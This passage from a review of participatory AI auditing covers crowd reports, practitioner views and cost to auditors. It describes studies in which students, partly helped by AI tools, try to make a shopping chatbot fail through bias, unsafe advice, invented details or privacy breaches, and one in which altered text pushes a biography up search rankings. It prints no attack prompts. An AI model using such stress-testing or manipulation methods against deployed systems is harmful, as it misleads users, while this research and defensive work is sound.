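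For a few reports, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the paid readers did not. The researchers suspect these reports came from members of groups with few representatives among the readers. A company that deleted every report most readers did not understand would lose these along with the badly written ones. The forum offers some protection, because people can explain their disagreements there.

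Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI for a living then reviewed the reports. All ten said the reports helped them understand the harm and would help them act on it. They especially valued the answers about why a picture was harmful and to whom. They also wanted a severity rating and tools for summarising large numbers of written answers. Three of the ten had advised on WeAudit's design, which may have made them more favourable.

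No finding from the study led to a reported change in any system. The practitioners read about a generator they did not work on and described how they might use such reports, so they were only giving an opinion on whether the reports would be useful.

### Why useful reports may change nothing

The 2023 interviews suggest that a company might ignore even a clear report because of who sent it. Eight of the 12 practitioners told Deng and colleagues that companies listen to some users more than others. One said a complaint from researchers at a major institute would take priority over the same complaint from a community college student, and that everything depended on users' "yelling power". Another described business teams ignoring reports from people outside a product's target audience.

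Companies also ask for numbers that small groups can't supply. Data scientists at one practitioner's company wanted large-scale evidence before approving a study with a new community, but the evidence didn't exist because the company had never treated that community as users. A manager told the same practitioner that presenting a complex story instead of a percentage was "distracting and counterproductive".

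Six practitioners mentioned the risk of bad publicity. At one company, users who had joined an audit looked for the worst outputs they could find and posted them on social media instead of reporting them. Several practitioners in the WeAudit study would first fix the problems that drew surprised comments on the forum, which they took as a sign of what might attract media attention. Deng and colleagues object that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed. It would also give familiar stereotypes lower priority, because they surprise nobody.

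Bias bounties such as Twitter's in 2021 already borrow from security research. Deng and colleagues suggest also adopting its disclosure deadlines. Auditors would keep a finding private for a fixed period and could publish it if the company hadn't fixed the problem by then. This would give companies time to respond while leaving users some power over what happens next.

### Auditing a shopping assistant with AI help

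WeAudit uses no AI to help its auditors. Park and colleagues added AI help to a similar process and, in February 2026, tested it on a chatbot that recommends products. The auditors were 71 students on one course, most with no auditing experience. Each had 12 minutes to find failures with AI help and 12 minutes without it, and about half started with the AI help.

The auditors looked for eight types of failure, including bias, unsafe recommendations, invented product details, privacy breaches and ignoring a shopper's budget. When auditors had AI help, one program suggested messages to send, a second examined the conversation for failures, and a third drafted the report. The auditors could change or reject anything these programs produced.

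| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts in total | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Different approaches tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The effect of AI help varied widely around the average. Thirty auditors did better with it, six did worse, and 35 found nothing with or without it. Individual auditors also tried a wider range of approaches with AI help, but the class as a whole did not, because together they had already tried every approach without it.

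Even the messages that auditors wrote themselves succeeded more often when AI help was available (12.9%, compared with 4.4% without it). The auditors may have learned from the suggestions, and 24 people said the suggestions had given them ideas they might not have had. Six said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one of them began writing messages in the same style.

Some of the increase in the success rate may also come from more generous marking, because auditors decided whether their own attempts had succeeded, and those with AI help had already seen the software's opinion. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts could judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. The success rates also combine all eight types of failure, so they don't show whether the help made anyone better at finding bias.

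### When a reviewer copies the software

The auditors rarely changed what the software gave them. It flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts made with AI help, and the auditor recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those (96%). Auditors submitted 150 of the 160 software-drafted reports unchanged. One participant felt less connected to these reports and said, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

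However, the auditors counted only 51 attempts as successes, so that total leaves out at least 224 of the 275 flagged attempts. They seem to have been more sceptical about whether an attempt had succeeded than about which label to give it.

Human review is most useful when people notice things the software doesn't. Suppose a person and a program each catch 60% of biased outputs, and their mistakes are independent. If the team acts on a flag from either one, it will catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. Now suppose the person accepts the program's verdict nine times out of ten and judges independently only once. The team will catch 60% + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6, or about 62%, so the person adds only about two percentage points despite being named on every verdict.

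The AI examiners also had limited independence from the shopping assistant, because they all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. If one version produces a stereotyped recommendation, a related version may fail to flag it. StereoTales found shared tendencies of this kind even among models from different companies.

Park and colleagues reserve two tasks for people. The auditor reads the assistant's replies and decides whether to continue, change direction or stop, and the company's staff decide which of the collected findings matter. The software suggests messages, possible failures and draft reports, and the auditor has the final say on each. Only the grouping of finished reports is fully automatic. The researchers present this division as one possible design, and their results suggest that a final say does little to protect human judgement when the software has already written the answer.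 Asking auditors to record their own verdict before seeing the software's would keep the two judgements separate, but the study didn't test this.

Four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to check the auditing software as well as the shopping assistant. They asked how recent the software's suggestions were and worried that the messages it generated would become too alike. They also wanted to repeat a successful attempt after a fix to see whether it still worked. To allow this, a report has to preserve the whole conversation and record which parts came from the auditing software.

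### Local knowledge in Hawaiʻi

A well-organised audit can still involve the wrong people. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, researchers held four one-hour workshops with 22 public school teachers on Oʻahu. Hawaiʻi requires its schools to teach Hawaiian culture and language, and about 40% of the participating teachers had used AI for tasks related to these subjects.

The teachers raised problems that a count of group representation would not detect. A chatbot had mixed up two traditional stories about the demigod Māui, one of which a teacher used in lessons. Generated pictures made Hawaiian culture look like something from the past. The researchers asked for a picture of a modern classroom in Hawaiʻi. The result would have received full marks on a test that rewarded including Native Hawaiians, but teachers objected that it looked old-fashioned and that all the children seemed to be Polynesian,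 unlike their own mixed classes.

The teachers also disagreed with each other. When the researchers showed them an AI-written maths puzzle about children picking pineapples, many found it offensive because of the part pineapple plantations played in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some saw no bias in it. Teachers who had recently moved from the mainland often knew less about local culture, so living in Hawaiʻi was not enough to make someone a good auditor of every output.

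The teachers designed tools that reflected local ideas about knowledge. A traditional story or proverb may have several legitimate versions, so checking an answer against a single correct text doesn't work. One group wanted to see who had written a source and who had taught that writer, because they would judge the source's reliability by this line of teachers.

The researchers chose the pineapple puzzle and the pictures, and they didn't run an automated test. The workshops therefore show what these teachers considered important, but not how much they would have found on their own.

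### Search results that scored well

A relevance score measures whether search results match a request, but people may expect more from a search engine. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) invited 21 people to workshops where they searched a copy of Wikipedia for "famous doctor". A simple keyword search scored 0.09 on a common measure of how well a system puts relevant results first, while a system based on a language model scored a perfect 1.

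Participants preferred the second list but noticed that it was mostly European men. One wrote, "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European." They also worried about repeatedly seeing Western sources across searches, which no score for a single search can capture.

This doesn't show that people outperform automated bias tests, because relevance scores don't measure bias. A program that counted the men and women in the list would have found the gender gap easily. The researchers had also prepared participants by showing them a search for "chemist" and pointing out the lack of diversity in the results.

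The same people then missed an obvious fault. The researchers altered the text of an unrelated person's biography so that it rose from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Participants accepted the list until workshop leaders prompted them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think participants trusted the system because it had done well earlier. This is plausible, but no comparison group saw the altered list without that earlier experience. Participants may also have been looking for unfairness by then, rather than tampering.

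### Recording benefits as well as harms

Automated tests often reduce a system to a pass or a fail, which frustrated participants in the Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) project. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes the project's workshops, where 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents examined two tools. One helps the Scottish health service predict which patients will need hospital treatment in the next year. The other, a prototype, analyses children's speech to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

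Quinn reports in *Public Input Could Make AI Fairer, Glasgow Study Finds* that the researchers set out to collect harms, but participants also wanted to record benefits. Participants asked for a third option for effects that are neither a pass nor a fail. For example, a prediction that someone will soon need hospital care might lead to earlier treatment but also cause needless worry. A developer who received only a list of harms might remove a feature that many patients valued.

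Quinn also writes that ordinary people can spot risks that technical audits routinely overlook, but does not name one in either tool. The researchers concluded that participants need considerable support to give useful feedback. The project released a free auditing tool in February 2026, which the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) says is for organisations, policymakers and the public.

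### What auditing costs the auditors

Paying per report is simple, but it doesn't compensate people for the time they spend finding nothing. Students using WeAudit tried an average of five sets of requests for each report they submitted. At the $5 a report that DeVos and colleagues paid, someone who submitted one report in the 40-minute session would earn $7.50 an hour, while someone who submitted nine would earn $67.50. Yet some of the reports practitioners valued most came from students who submitted few.

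One practitioner worried that people paid for their time would only pretend to explore. Still, the workshops paid this way without apparent difficulty. The search study gave participants £40 for two and a half hours, and the Hawaiʻi study gave teachers a $40 gift card for one hour. Paying for time is easier in supervised sessions than on an open website, where nobody can see who is working.

Pay should also cover work other than reporting. Seven of WeAudit's nine most frequent commenters submitted only one or two reports, and one said that discussing other people's findings was more enjoyable and instructive than auditing. Deng and colleagues suggest letting people choose small tasks that suit their time and knowledge, and argue that the companies that benefit should pay for those tasks.

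Repeated exposure to offensive material may do more lasting harm than low pay. Deng and colleagues (2023) warn of long-term psychological harm, but they base this on research into content moderators and did not measure it in auditors. The most direct evidence comes from the PLACES challenge in Punjab, where many participants used the project's counsellor. They wanted support, but it is unclear how much of their distress came from the pictures. Software that writes the test messages could spare people from inventing offensive ones, but they would still have to read the replies. Park and colleagues did not measure whether their system reduced distress.

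Auditing burdens some people more than others, because the people best able to recognise a slur or stereotype are often its targets. The WeAudit team chose students for its first trial partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an unfinished tool, so the trial can't show how well the tool serves those communities. Allies could share the work, but they might miss offensive content, as an ally from the mainland might have done with the pineapple puzzle.

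Auditing gave the teachers in Hawaiʻi more work, although AI was supposed to make their job easier, and some felt they had to double-check every answer. Teachers in the Hawaiian-language programme also feared that others would misuse materials they put online. To correct a chatbot's version of a traditional story, a teacher may have to supply the right version, which a company could then use to train a model without giving anything back. The researchers therefore recommend that the community itself store the reports and decide who may see them. Some teachers wanted state education officials to run such a system, while others wanted no government involvement.
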